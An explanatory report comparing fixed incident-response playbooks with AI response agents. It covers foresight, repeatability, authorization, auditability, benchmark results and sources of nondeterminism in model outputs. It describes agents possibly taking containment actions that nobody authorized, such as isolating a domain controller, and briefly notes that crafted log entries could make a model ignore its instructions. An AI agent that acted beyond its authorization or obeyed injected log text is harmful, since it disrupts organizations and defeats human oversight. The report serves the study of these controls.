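# Predictability and auditability of AI-composed incident response compared with fixed playbooks

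## Fixed playbooks, response agents and the dispute between them

Incident response is the work of detecting an attack on an organization's computers, stopping it and repairing the damage. In large organizations, a team called a security operations center (SOC) does this work. For about a decade, these teams have automated part of their response with playbooks, which are workflows whose steps and branches people write, review and approve before any incident. Software vendors now also sell response agents, which are language models that read the evidence during an incident, choose response steps one after another and call other software to carry them out.

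With a playbook, a person decides weeks or months before an attack which action a certain kind of alert should trigger. An agent chooses during the attack, and it may choose an action that nobody in the organization has considered. This lets agents handle situations that no playbook covers, but it also makes it harder for people to say beforehand what an agent will do, show who allowed it, and explain it to an auditor afterwards.

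### From an alert to a containment action

A SOC works from logs. Firewalls, servers and applications record their own activity, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what programs do on each laptop and server. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects these records, compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. A security chief interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a study of 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organizations, spoke of millions of log entries a day.

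Many alerts are false alarms, so an analyst first triages each one, checking whether it is real and how urgent it is. If it is real, someone investigates which machine and account are involved, what program caused the alert, and whether the same signs appear elsewhere. The next step is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. Two common forms are isolating a host, which cuts a machine off from the network except for its link to the security team's tools, and disabling an account. Removing the attacker's software and restoring systems come later.

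Automation is most tempting for containment, because an attacker can move to the next machine while an analyst is still reading about the first. Mistakes in automated containment also do the most harm, since a mistaken lookup only wastes a second but a mistaken isolation creates a self-inflicted outage.

### What a playbook does

The word "playbook" is older than security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software, which turned written procedures into programs. The *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, are written procedures that people at federal agencies read and follow. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from Australia's national cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, defines a SOAR as a platform that automates the response to unusual activity by applying predefined playbooks,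 which draw on the organization's incident response and business continuity plans.

Microsoft, for example, defines a playbook in Sentinel, its SIEM product, as a collection of response actions and logic that runs as a routine, either automatically when a particular alert arrives or when an analyst starts it by hand. Microsoft supplies hundreds of ready-made playbooks, including some that block a user, isolate a machine, or send a message asking whether a user's account is compromised. Microsoft notes that if an account and a machine are both compromised, a playbook can block the account and isolate the machine before the SOC hears of the incident.

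In a hypothetical incident of that kind, a workstation in the finance department contacts a server that attackers are known to use for sending instructions to infected machines. The workstation is logged in with an administrator account that is also in use on a domain controller, the server that handles logins for the whole organization.

Suppose the SOC has a playbook that is triggered by the EDR alert about the outgoing connection. The playbook checks a threat intelligence service to see whether the address belongs to an attacker, looks up the type of machine that made the connection in the asset inventory, and uses the EDR software to find which account is logged in there. It then branches on the results. If the address is not on the attacker list, the playbook opens a ticket for an analyst and stops. If the machine is a server, it pages an engineer and stops, because isolating a server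 can take down a service that people depend on. If the machine is a workstation, it isolates the workstation and disables the account. Finally, it records every lookup result and action in a ticket and notifies the analyst on duty.

Ordinary code evaluates each branch as a comparison, and the whole playbook runs in seconds. In this incident, though, no step checks where else the account is in use, so the ticket does not mention the domain controller. Disabling an account generally blocks new logins without ending open sessions. An attacker who has reached the domain controller may therefore keep working there while the analyst reads a ticket that lists two successful containment actions. The playbook's author could add a branch for this case, but only after thinking of it.

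### What a response agent does

*Building effective agents* (2024), by the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes workflows from agents in a way that fits this field well. In a workflow, predefined code paths coordinate language models and tools, while in an agent the model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) adds that a fully autonomous agent decides which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop.

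An agent is a loop around a language model. The surrounding software gives the model standing instructions, the alert, and descriptions of the tools it may call. The model then produces a request, for example to list every open session of a certain account. Ordinary code carries out the request and returns the result as text. The software adds that text to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model indicates that the work is finished, when it requests something from a person, or when it reaches a step limit.

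Response agents often use the same tools as playbooks. In *Cortex AgentiX* (2026), a product interview, the lead product manager at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks explains that the company wrapped its customers' existing scripts, playbooks and integrations as actions, each with a strict input and output format. A filter shows the model only the few actions relevant to the case. When a tool returns an error, the agent treats it as new evidence and retries, tries something else, or stops and asks for what is missing. In a playbook, by contrast, someone has to write the handling for each error in advance.

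Some research systems fall between the two designs. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes a SOAR system in which the model reads a plain-language playbook and branches according to intermediate results. *AgentSOC* (2026) goes further and uses no fixed template. It assembles the workflow according to context from a few basic actions, such as revoking a session, restricting privileges or only monitoring.

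An agent handling the finance workstation might compose either response in the two right-hand columns below. These responses are also invented, but neither requires anything unusual.

| | Playbook | Agent, response A | Agent, response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | Attacker list; type of machine; account logged in | Attacker list; all open sessions of the account | Attacker list; all open sessions of the account; the account's last hour of commands on the domain controller |
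| Actions, in order | Isolate workstation; disable account; open ticket | End all of the account's sessions; disable account; isolate workstation; open ticket as a possible takeover of the domain | Isolate workstation; increase monitoring of the domain controller; ask the on-call administrator before disabling the account; open ticket |
| Main danger | Attacker keeps an open session on the domain controller | Interrupts an administrator in the middle of legitimate work | Attacker keeps a working administrator account until somebody answers |

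Response A deals with the account first, because anyone who controls an administrator session on a domain controller can create new accounts with any rights they like. Response B is based on the judgment that the commands on the domain controller look like routine maintenance. Experienced analysts could defend either response, and both take into account a fact that the playbook missed. But they leave the administrator account in opposite states, and a security manager who read the agent's instructions the day before could not have predicted which one the agent would choose. An agent with permission to isolate any host could also have isolated the domain controller, which would have prevented almost everyone in the organization from logging in.

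### Four properties inside "predictable and auditable"

A buyer who asks for predictable, auditable automation is asking for four things, and a system can have some of them without the others.

Foresight is predictability in the strict sense: the extent to which one can say, before an incident, which action paths the system may take. An action path is the ordered list of actions, with their targets, in one incident. Anyone who reads the example playbook can list its outcomes: it opens a ticket, pages an engineer, or isolates a workstation and disables an account. An agent's instructions and tool list show what it could do, which is a far larger set than the playbook's outcomes.

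Repeatability is how often the same incident data produces the same decision, action path and targets. Playbooks are repeatable by construction as long as the systems they query return the same answers, but agents may not be. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), six national agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn that an agent can take different actions on prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text it has read, or changes in its environment.

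Authorization concerns who agreed to the action and when. Someone signed off the playbook, including the step that disables the account. There may be no such sign-off for response A, although the organization could have granted a standing authorization (advance approval of a class of actions under stated conditions) or built in an approval gate, where the system must wait for a person. A list of permitted actions is not enough by itself. Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOCpilot* that a plan drafted by a language model can consist entirely of valid actions and still omit a mandatory step, put steps in the wrong order or skip a required approval.

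The last property, explanation, is the ability to establish afterwards what the system did and why. A playbook's log shows which condition was true and which branch ran as a result. The reason for the condition is elsewhere, in a design document or in the memory of an engineer who may have left. An agent produces plenty of text about its reasons, but the six agencies caution that long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, often repetitive and loosely structured, from which reviewers struggle to extract anything useful.

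An auditor needs both authorization and explanation, and neither follows from a response being repeatable or predictable. A model that always returns response A for the same incident data is repeatable, even if nobody foresaw that response. If an agent can only isolate a workstation or call an analyst, its owner knows the possible outcomes in advance but not which one will occur on a given night. A manager can approve response B at two in the morning without anyone having predicted it. A complete, well-explained log can describe an action that no one had the authority to take.

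A playbook can score well on all four and still be wrong, as the example playbook does when it leaves the attacker on the domain controller. ASD's ACSC warns in its SOAR guidance that a badly configured or maintained platform may mistake ordinary behavior for an incident and isolate legitimate users and systems, disrupting services. It considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organizations without an experienced security team. Thurner and colleagues cite earlier research by Stevens and others, which found that many playbooks written for people lack clarity and detail, especially for less experienced analysts.

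Agents make wrong calls as well. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, since a large encrypted transfer in the middle of the night looks just like it. A faulty rule fails the same way each time, so an engineer who finds the fault can fix it for good, whereas an agent's error may not recur when the engineer tries to reproduce it.

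### Three positions on who should choose the steps

Vendors have taken three positions in this dispute, and most of them sell the arrangement they recommend. Their publications are good evidence of what they believe, or at least want customers to believe, but poor evidence of how well the products work.

The cautious approach is to run a fixed workflow in which the model is only one step. The automation vendor Tines describes an example in *AI SOC*. An EDR detection starts a workflow, which looks up the suspicious indicator and the host's history. A model reads the results and fills in fields that the team has defined, including a risk rating, an explanation and a recommended action. The workflow closes known false positives automatically. Anything involving containment goes to an on-call engineer, who approves or overrides it with one click, and the workflow contains the host only after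 that decision. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), which sorts playbooks by how much they leave to the model, has a "hybrid" category that closely matches this design. In a hybrid playbook, the steps are fixed and the model only interprets, classifies or summarizes evidence, without deciding how to respond.

Here every containment step has an author and an approver, but the workflow limits the engineer to the actions built into it. In the finance incident, the model might well write in its explanation that the account has a session open on the domain controller. If the workflow has no action for ending sessions, the engineer has to leave it and end the session by hand.

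This position has support from people who are not selling SOC automation. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's general guide for developers, recommends looking for the simplest solution that works and using workflows for well-defined tasks, because workflows are more predictable and consistent. The six-agency guidance on agents from ASD's ACSC advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out letting an agent disable an administrator account on its own.

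Others want the agent to compose the response, and they argue mostly by criticizing playbooks. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) says that playbooks depend on security experts to configure them and that their actions are often too generic for non-experts to interpret and carry out easily. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) adds that playbooks are hard to keep current as threats and systems change, and claims that its own model-based planner produces more precise actions without experts to configure it. The security vendor Elastic, in *What is an agentic security operations platform?*, tells buyers that deterministic automation breaks when attackers depart from the expected pattern, while an agent can reason through an attack it has never seen.

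Advocates of this view disagree about how much humans should be involved. Elastic has the agent investigate and build the plan, but an analyst must approve every action before it runs. Palo Alto Networks requires approval for high-risk steps when needed but lets customers choose the degree of autonomy, and they may let the agent's plan run from end to end. Curt Aubley, listed as chief executive of Sevii in eSecurity Planet's profile *Curt Aubley*, argues for more autonomy. In the full title of *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026), he says it is time to take AI "off the leash", and in *The Defender's Dilemma* (Aubley, 2026), he calls autonomous AI essential because traditional approaches are struggling to keep pace.

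A third group lets agents reason freely inside limits that the model cannot change. The vendor D3 Security, in *AI SOC Anxiety*, argues that customers have been writing their controls at the wrong level. It retells a case from the automation practitioner Filip Stojkovski, published in a blog edition sponsored by D3's own product. A SOC had more than 200 automations, each tied to one detection, and they broke whenever a supplier changed an interface or a log format. Eventually the team needed more engineers than analysts. D3 would replace most of these automations with a small number of policies, such as "any action on domain controllers requires human approval." Another vendor, BlinkOps, argues in *AI SOC vs SOAR* (2026) that the limits should be in the code beneath the model, where they hold whatever the model reads, because a cleverly worded log entry might cause the model to ignore an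 instruction in its prompt.

Research designs take much the same approach. *AgentSOC* checks each assembled workflow against business impact, dependencies and compliance requirements, then sends high-impact workflows to analysts and lets the rest run. The least restricted type in *Progressive Crystallization* lets an agent read anything within a bounded scope but requires a person's approval before it makes changes.

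The effect of D3's rule also depends heavily on its wording. Response A ends a session on the domain controller, so the agent would have to wait for a person. Disabling the account changes an entry in the organization's user directory, which the domain controller stores. The policy's author must decide in advance whether that counts as an action "on" the domain controller. Setting fixed limits therefore still requires foresight, though about boundaries rather than the whole sequences a playbook has to specify.

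The camps differ less than their marketing suggests. Palo Alto Networks sells ordinary playbooks, playbooks with some AI tasks, and agents. BlinkOps runs fixed workflows and agents on one platform and recommends fixed workflows for stable, well-documented processes. Tines and Elastic both have a person review the plan before containment, but they differ in whether an engineer wrote that plan in advance or a model wrote it moments earlier.

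Practitioners also disagree. Most of those whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed rejected language models for core security decisions such as detection and incident analysis. One analyst called automated response too risky. Another thought acting late was the greater risk, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chiefs in the study considered automation unavoidable given the number of alerts, and one of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, was already using a language model on alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. These are opinions from a small and self-selected group, and the interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the earlier ones concern models much less capable than today's. The argument about unlocking accounts is sound for an ordinary employee but weaker for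 the finance incident, where the locked-out person may be the administrator who does the unlocking.

Much of the public argument for agents is about speed, and advocates claim more than they can support. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, writes as MalwareTech (2026) in *Machine Speed is a lie* that attacks have run at machine speed for decades. The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 doubled its number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds. Hutchins adds that language models are among the slowest forms of automation, and that the defenses that stop even the fastest attacks work without them. ASD's ACSC likewise says that ordinary SOAR software can match the pace of automated attacks, to the extent that it automates the response.

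The need for speed is a reason to automate, and perhaps to remove human approval, but it is not a reason to prefer an agent to a playbook, which will nearly always finish first. Elastic's own case runs into this difficulty, because the company says both that containment must run faster than a human queue can process and that a human approves every action. Coverage is a better argument for agents, since incidents like the one on the finance workstation keep turning up in combinations that nobody has written a branch for.

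## How many responses are possible, and what fixed sequences miss

The example playbook for the finance workstation can end in only three ways, and a reviewer can read all three before anyone switches it on. A larger playbook with six yes/no decisions has at most 2^6 = 64 paths, and usually fewer, because some answers end the run early. At ten minutes a path, an engineer could review all 64 in less than eleven hours.

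Now take a response agent that may use five types of action on any of 200 machines and accounts. It has 5 × 200 = 1,000 possible first steps, and 1,000 again for each step after that. The number of possible four-step responses is therefore

(5 × 200)^4 = 1,000^4 = 10^12,

or a trillion. A reviewer who needed only one second for each would be reading for almost 32,000 years.

The trillion is a rough figure that includes some pairings that make no sense, such as cutting a user account off from the network. Excluding sequences that repeat a step lowers the total only to about 994 billion. Counting different orders of the same four steps as one response lowers it further, to about 41 billion, but order often matters. For example, an agent that ends an attacker's session before disabling the account gives the attacker a moment to log in again.

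A fair count should also include playbook targets. The step "isolate the workstation in the alert" could apply to any of the 200 workstations, which makes at most 64 × 200 = 12,800 combinations of path and target. A reviewer doesn't have to read each one, because a single line of code picks the machine and checking that line covers every case. An agent has no such line to check, because the model picks the target from whatever it has just read.

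A playbook could reach a trillion paths too, but it would need about 40 yes/no decisions in a single run. Each extra decision at most doubles the playbook's paths, while each extra step multiplies the agent's possible sequences by a thousand. A short catalog of permitted actions and targets reduces the agent's total, and with ten targets instead of 200, it falls to 6.25 million sequences. Without a catalog, the possible sequences can't be counted. The planner in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* doesn't restrict the form of an action, which may be a single command or a whole procedure written in plain text.

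### Testing before deployment

A team can run each of the playbook's 64 paths once in a test environment, with made-up alerts, and see every sequence of steps it can produce. That doesn't prove the playbook is right, since a lookup may return bad data during a real incident. A million test runs of the agent, each producing a different sequence, would cover only one millionth of its four-step sequences.

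Most of the trillion possible responses will never happen, because a competent model doesn't choose actions unrelated to the incident, such as isolating four printers after a suspicious login. If the evidence usually leaves three sensible choices at each of four steps, the agent has 3^4 = 81 likely responses, which is close to the playbook's 64. But which 81 they are depends on the incident, so nobody can list them beforehand.

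The improbable sequences also remain possible. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the usual calculation never gives any of them exactly zero. The surrounding software can discard the least likely tokens and reject malformed requests, but this doesn't help much with the dangerous cases, because a request to isolate the domain controller is as well formed as a request to isolate a laptop.

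So testing an agent mostly means estimating how often it goes wrong. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* includes a formula for what a limited number of tests can establish. Let h be the true probability that the model generates a useless action, and let ĥ be the share of useless actions among L test samples. Then

P(h ≥ ĥ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L).

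The chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more shrinks as the number of samples grows. The researchers tested 30 sample actions and wanted 99% confidence. With those numbers, the formula gives an ε of about 0.28, so even if all 30 actions were flawless, the true error rate could be as high as 28%. Reducing ε to one percentage point takes about 23,000 samples, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes 2.3 million.

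A tighter calculation is possible for an agent that makes no mistakes in testing. An agent that does harm in one incident out of 1,000 has a probability of 0.999^n of passing n independent tests, which falls below 1% only after about 4,600 tests. A SOC that ran fewer tests and then let the agent handle 1,000 incidents a month could not confidently rule out an average of one harmful response a month. Both calculations also assume that the tests resemble real incidents, but attackers change their methods and have reason to look for cases the testers didn't think of.

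The same three researchers propose a safeguard in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*. The model suggests several actions and predicts how long recovery would take after each one. If the predictions differ too much, the system abstains and gets feedback, for example from an expert or a trial on a virtual copy of the network. The researchers set the threshold using past cases in which the model's choice was a hallucination, and prove that at most a chosen share of similar cases will get through. A limit of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 such past cases, because with fewer the system always abstains.

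This guarantee covers how often the model errs, but not what it does when it errs. The paper counts an action as hallucinated if it fails to shorten the expected time to recovery. That includes both patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist, which wastes some time, and shutting down an unrelated system, which causes an outage. A SOC manager would want separate error rates for these two kinds of mistake.

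### When the fixed path does the harm

Supporters of playbooks answer complaints about rigidity with the good point that a fixed path is predictable even when it is wrong, which makes its faults easier to repair. The best-documented test of this is antivirus software, which has long applied fixed detections and actions to very large numbers of machines without human intervention.

On January 13, 2023, an update to Microsoft Defender made a rule about Office macros match files that had nothing to do with macros. Defender then deleted the matching files, mostly shortcuts that people click to open programs (Woodgate, 2023, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*). The fault affected customers who had installed certain updates and set the rule to block. A corrected update stopped the deletions but did not restore the shortcuts, so administrators had to run a repair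 script on their machines.

An update from the antivirus company McAfee did more damage on April 21, 2010, when it mistook svchost.exe, a core Windows file, for a virus. Microsoft (2010) warned that Windows XP machines would restart repeatedly once McAfee's software quarantined the file. According to Infopackets' *McAfee Update Crashes 'Hundreds of Thousands' XP PCs*, 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's medical school crashed, and police in Lexington, Kentucky, had to write reports by hand. McAfee said that fewer than 0.5% of its customers were affected. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* attributes the error to a change in the company's quality assurance environment, an example of how a fixed rule that is easy to test can still be released without the right test.

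It happened again in 2026, when Defender classified two DigiCert root certificates as malware after an update on April 30. Windows relies on root certificates to decide which websites and signed programs to trust. Azerbaijan's government cyber emergency team warned in *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* that the error could disrupt both kinds of check across whole companies. Underhill (2026) writes in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that administrators reported Defender had removed the certificates from some machines, and that IT teams had to work out whether they faced a real attack. The repair was easier this time. DigiCert told customers in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026) that a further update should restore the certificates automatically.

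None of these was a SOAR playbook, but a playbook that acts on alerts without human approval can fail in the same way. The customers hit in 2023 had chosen to let the rule block whatever it matched, but could not have foreseen that an update would make it match ordinary shortcuts. Similarly, a reviewer who approves all 64 paths of a playbook has approved the response to each alert without checking whether the alerts will be correct. If a bad update flagged every workstation as infected, the example playbook, working as designed, could isolate all of them within minutes.

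The reply still holds for the cleanup. Because every machine had gone wrong in the same way, Woodgate could publish the numbers of the faulty updates, a search query that found the affected machines, and one script that repaired them. Even so, ten days after the incident the script had reached version 5.0, and Microsoft had confirmed a way to recreate start menu links for only some of the affected programs. If an agent made a different mistake on each machine, there might be no common query or script. It's less clear that an agent's mistakes would vary that much, since a thousand copies of one agent share one model and may all misread the same log entry.

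### What a fixed investigation leaves out

A fixed sequence can omit a useful check as well as repeat a step harmfully. The finance playbook had no step for finding where else the administrator account was in use. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents find that a fixed list of lookups does not. All five authors work at the security vendor Legion Security, so they have an interest in the result, but they describe their method in detail and have released the benchmark.

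Their software simulates a company, with employees, devices and a month of records covering logins, emails, files, programs and network traffic. It adds innocent behavior that looks suspicious, such as late-night work, logins from abroad, bulk file copying and bursts of failed login attempts. It then inserts an attack based on one of 74 scenarios written by a security expert, which range from a single stolen password file to thefts that unfold over weeks. The software picks a new victim and new attacker addresses each time. The agent receives only a short alert, for example that a certain employee received a suspicious email, and has to find the rest of the attack with the kind of search tools a security operations center uses.

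The researchers compared five agent designs:

- Direct, in which the model freely alternates between thinking and using tools.
- ReAct, in which it must write out its reasoning before every tool call.
- See-Plan-Act, in which it writes a plan, carries it out, and may ask to revise it.
- Reflexion, in which a second prompt criticizes the draft report and the agent fills the gaps.
- Multi-Agent, in which a coordinator hands out tasks to specialists in email, identity, cloud systems and so on.

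All five ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and could call the model up to 20 times. They faced five fresh versions of every scenario in a healthcare company with about 600,000 recorded events, and of half the scenarios in a larger company with more than two million.

Depending on the design and the company, 89% to 97% of the attack events came up during the agents' investigations, and the reports contained 91% to 96% of the conclusions that the scenario's author expected. The agents did worse on indicators of compromise, which are traces that belong to the attacker, such as an internet address or a domain name. They reported 82% to 88% of the true indicators (recall), but only 61% to 72% of the indicators they reported were true (precision).

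The results below are averaged over the five designs and grouped by length of attack. In each pair, the first number is for the healthcare company and the second is for the larger company.

| Type of attack | Scenarios | Attack events found | Indicator recall | Indicator precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, over in minutes | 4 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.56 / 0.59 |
| Several steps within hours | 44 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.72 |
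| Campaign over several days | 26 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.68 |

The fixed baseline, which the paper calls the Golden Workflow, is close to a SOAR playbook. Ordinary code sends each alert to one of four investigation sequences according to the product that raised it. The sequences have 13 steps for a stolen account, 19 for phishing, 14 for malware and 15 for data theft. A step can use earlier results, for example by looking up every outside address in the login history, but no model chooses any step. Two runs on the same data make identical tool calls. The workflow uses the agents' language model only at the end, to write up the evidence.

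Amouyal and colleagues report that the agents significantly outperformed this workflow on recall and on indicator F1, a single score that combines precision and recall. The agents' average precision and recall correspond to an F1 of roughly 0.70 to 0.79, but the paper and its appendices don't give the workflow's scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. The workflow might even have had higher precision than the agents, since a low enough recall would still give it a lower F1.

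The step lists make the direction of the result believable. None of the four sequences uses the cloud tools, although nine of the scenarios are attacks on cloud services. The sequence for stolen accounts checks whether an attacker's address has been used against other employees, but the five steps after that return to the original victim, so no step follows up on the others, a gap similar to the one in the finance incident. In another example, an employee mails confidential files to a private account. The alert comes from the email security product, so the code runs the phishing sequence, and most of that sequence's steps examine the senders, links and attachments of mail the employee received.

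Some of these gaps are specific to this baseline, though. The researchers left out steps that detonate suspicious files in an isolated environment, because the simulation has no such service, and a step that analyzes commands, because they had ruled out model calls during the run. A real SOC could also write more than four sequences and add the cloud lookups in an afternoon. The result shows that these four playbooks were too narrow, but it is weaker evidence against the larger, better maintained collection that an experienced team might have.

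A fixed list also has the advantage of never skipping a step. The data theft sequence, for example, always pulls 90 days of earlier warnings about the employee. The agents were weakest on cases like this, which develop slowly. They reported only 38% to 75% of the expected findings when an attacker redirected a payment through normal-looking emails over several weeks, and 52% to 72% when an employee downloaded files in bulk before resigning. The paper doesn't break down the workflow's results by scenario, so we can't tell whether the workflow did better on these cases.

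The benchmark may overstate the performance of both approaches because its threat intelligence tool, which reports whether an address or file is known to be malicious, draws on the simulation's own list of attack indicators. A real service would often have no record of a domain that the attacker registered the day before. The researchers did not test removing this tool. When they removed most of the others, leaving only database queries and threat intelligence, the ReAct agent's event recall fell by just seven points, from 0.91 to 0.84.

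Tripling the suspicious but harmless activity lowered the ReAct agent's precision only from 0.69 to 0.67, and tripling the number of events lowered it only to 0.65. The choice of model mattered more than this extra noise. In a smaller trial with four other models and one version of each scenario, precision ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, and the setup that reached 0.85 reported only 37% of the expected findings. All of these models have since had successors, so the exact scores will soon be out of date.

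LEGION measures investigation, not containment, because its agents could read records but could not isolate machines or disable accounts. Low precision becomes a bigger problem when a system acts on its own findings. If a SOC automatically blocked everything on these agents' lists, roughly three or four of every ten blocks would hit something unrelated to the attack. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that autonomous use would be difficult at this level. Their results fit best with an arrangement in which an agent investigates and something more restricted, either a person or a fixed workflow, determines what to shut off.

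### Generated plans and written playbooks

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* compares its generated plans with playbooks more directly, but only in a discussion, without an experiment. These playbooks are documents for people to read, such as CISA's, not SOAR workflows. A generated plan is two or three pages long, while a playbook often has more than 40 pages, many of them on general principles that don't help with the incident at hand. The researchers present their plans as a complement to playbooks and intend both as advice to an operator.

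Their claim that the plans are more specific is plausible. A playbook written last year can include a step for isolating infected servers, but it can't identify which server is infected. The reference plan for one of the paper's ransomware incidents includes the address of the machine to unplug, the outside address to block, and an instruction to copy the disk before wiping it. Generated plans are not always that good. In another example, the model on its own produced only "isolate host" for a vulnerability it had never seen in training, and it suggested fixes for that vulnerability after the system had looked up information about it.

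The researchers compared their planner with other language models on logs from 25 incidents. The planner is a small model that they trained on 68,000 examples, nearly all of them written by larger models. They counted one unit of time for each action, or two if the action included superfluous steps. The planner needed 13.46 units on average to recover from an incident, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three general models. About 8% of the planner's actions were ineffective, and 3% of its recoveries failed. They didn't test a playbook, so these results can't show whether an operator would have recovered faster with the plan than with the 40-page playbook.

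Operators would also have to check a three-page generated plan while the attacker is still inside the network, whereas a team can debate a 40-page playbook for weeks before it needs it. The researchers expect operators to spend less time sifting through logs and more time validating the plan, and they consider human oversight necessary for critical decisions.

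## Whether the same incident gets the same response twice

An operator who successfully tests a generated plan has only weak evidence about the next run. If the same logs came in again an hour later, the agent might write a different plan, such as response B to the finance incident instead of response A.

An agent can respond differently to an identical alert because of random choices during text generation, rounding differences in the hardware that runs the model, different results from the tools, or a new version of the model.

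### Random choices

The probabilities that a language model gives to possible next tokens come from scores, which a formula called softmax converts. The surrounding software then usually draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. If zᵢ is the score of token i, then

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

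*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. These actions have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 respectively, which give them probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 87%.

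The chance that two runs make the same choice is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.47 at a temperature of 1 and 0.76 at 0.5. Over four such choices at the lower temperature, two runs would agree on all four only about a third of the time. Most real choices are more lopsided than this one, but an agent makes hundreds or thousands of them in an incident.

A SOC can remove most of this randomness. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so starting it from the same value (a seed) repeats them exactly as long as the scores stay the same. At temperature zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

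### Rounding at temperature zero

The output can still vary at temperature zero because the model's scores can change. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a different score.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the score for "isolate" is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04. If the computer starts with 10.0 and adds the contributions one at a time, it rounds 10.04 back to 10.0 each time, so the total is 10.0. If it adds the four small numbers first, it gets 0.16, then 10.16, which it rounds to 10.2. Suppose the score for "disable" is 10.1. The agent disables an account in the first case and isolates a machine in the second, although the temperature is zero both times.

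Real chips round more finely, so this can happen only when two scores are nearly tied. The order of addition depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers save time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip divides up its additions differently for batches of different sizes. A SOC's request can therefore get a different response depending on how many other customers' requests arrive at the same time.

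Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then with batching. Each output was 512 tokens long. Most pairs of outputs matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first difference, they usually diverged immediately, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. A short tool call will therefore usually come out the same, but an agent that reasons for thousands of tokens before acting has many more chances to reach a near-tie.

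This can happen even without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes an experiment with 80 multi-step tool-use tasks at temperature zero, with a fixed seed and only one request on the server at a time. The researchers varied whether the server used prefix caching, a common speed-up that reuses stored calculations for text already processed. Prefix caching suits agents because they resend their whole history at every step.

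With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token. With caching on, the model Qwen2.5-7B produced different output from the uncached run in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when compressed to four bits per number. Two cached runs of the compressed model differed in 20% to 29% of tasks at the server's default settings, depending on the order of the tasks. These figures count differences in output, which don't always mean a different action. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy, so an average benchmark score would not reveal this variation.

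### The cost of exact repetition

SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, has a deterministic mode that makes a server add numbers in the same order every time, whatever the batch size. Gond and colleagues found that this mode reduced throughput on a large backlog of requests by 24% to 36%, depending on the workload. With 18 live requests arriving per second, the median response time rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds. With that delay, an agent that calls the model a dozen times before it isolates a machine would take about a minute and a half longer.

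A request that needs deterministic output also slows the other requests sharing the server. In one test, the server generated 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests and 931 for eleven. When the eleventh request needed deterministic output, the whole batch slowed to about 415 tokens per second, 55% less than with eleven ordinary requests.

LLM-42, the researchers' own system, reached 911 tokens per second in the same test, 2% below the ordinary speed. It generates tokens normally, then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If a recalculated token differs, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from there. Requests that don't need exact repetition skip the check. Even when every request needed the check, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other.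 The researchers tested only Llama-3.1-8B, which is far smaller than the models behind most commercial agents.

A SOC that runs its own model could use either method. One that rents a model usually can't control how the provider groups requests. Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed generally doesn't remove this variation in managed services.

Deterministic serving guarantees the same output only for identical input. Two alerts about the same attack technique will differ at least in their timestamps, so neither LLM-42 nor SGLang guarantees that a model will respond to both in the same way.

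### Tools and models that change

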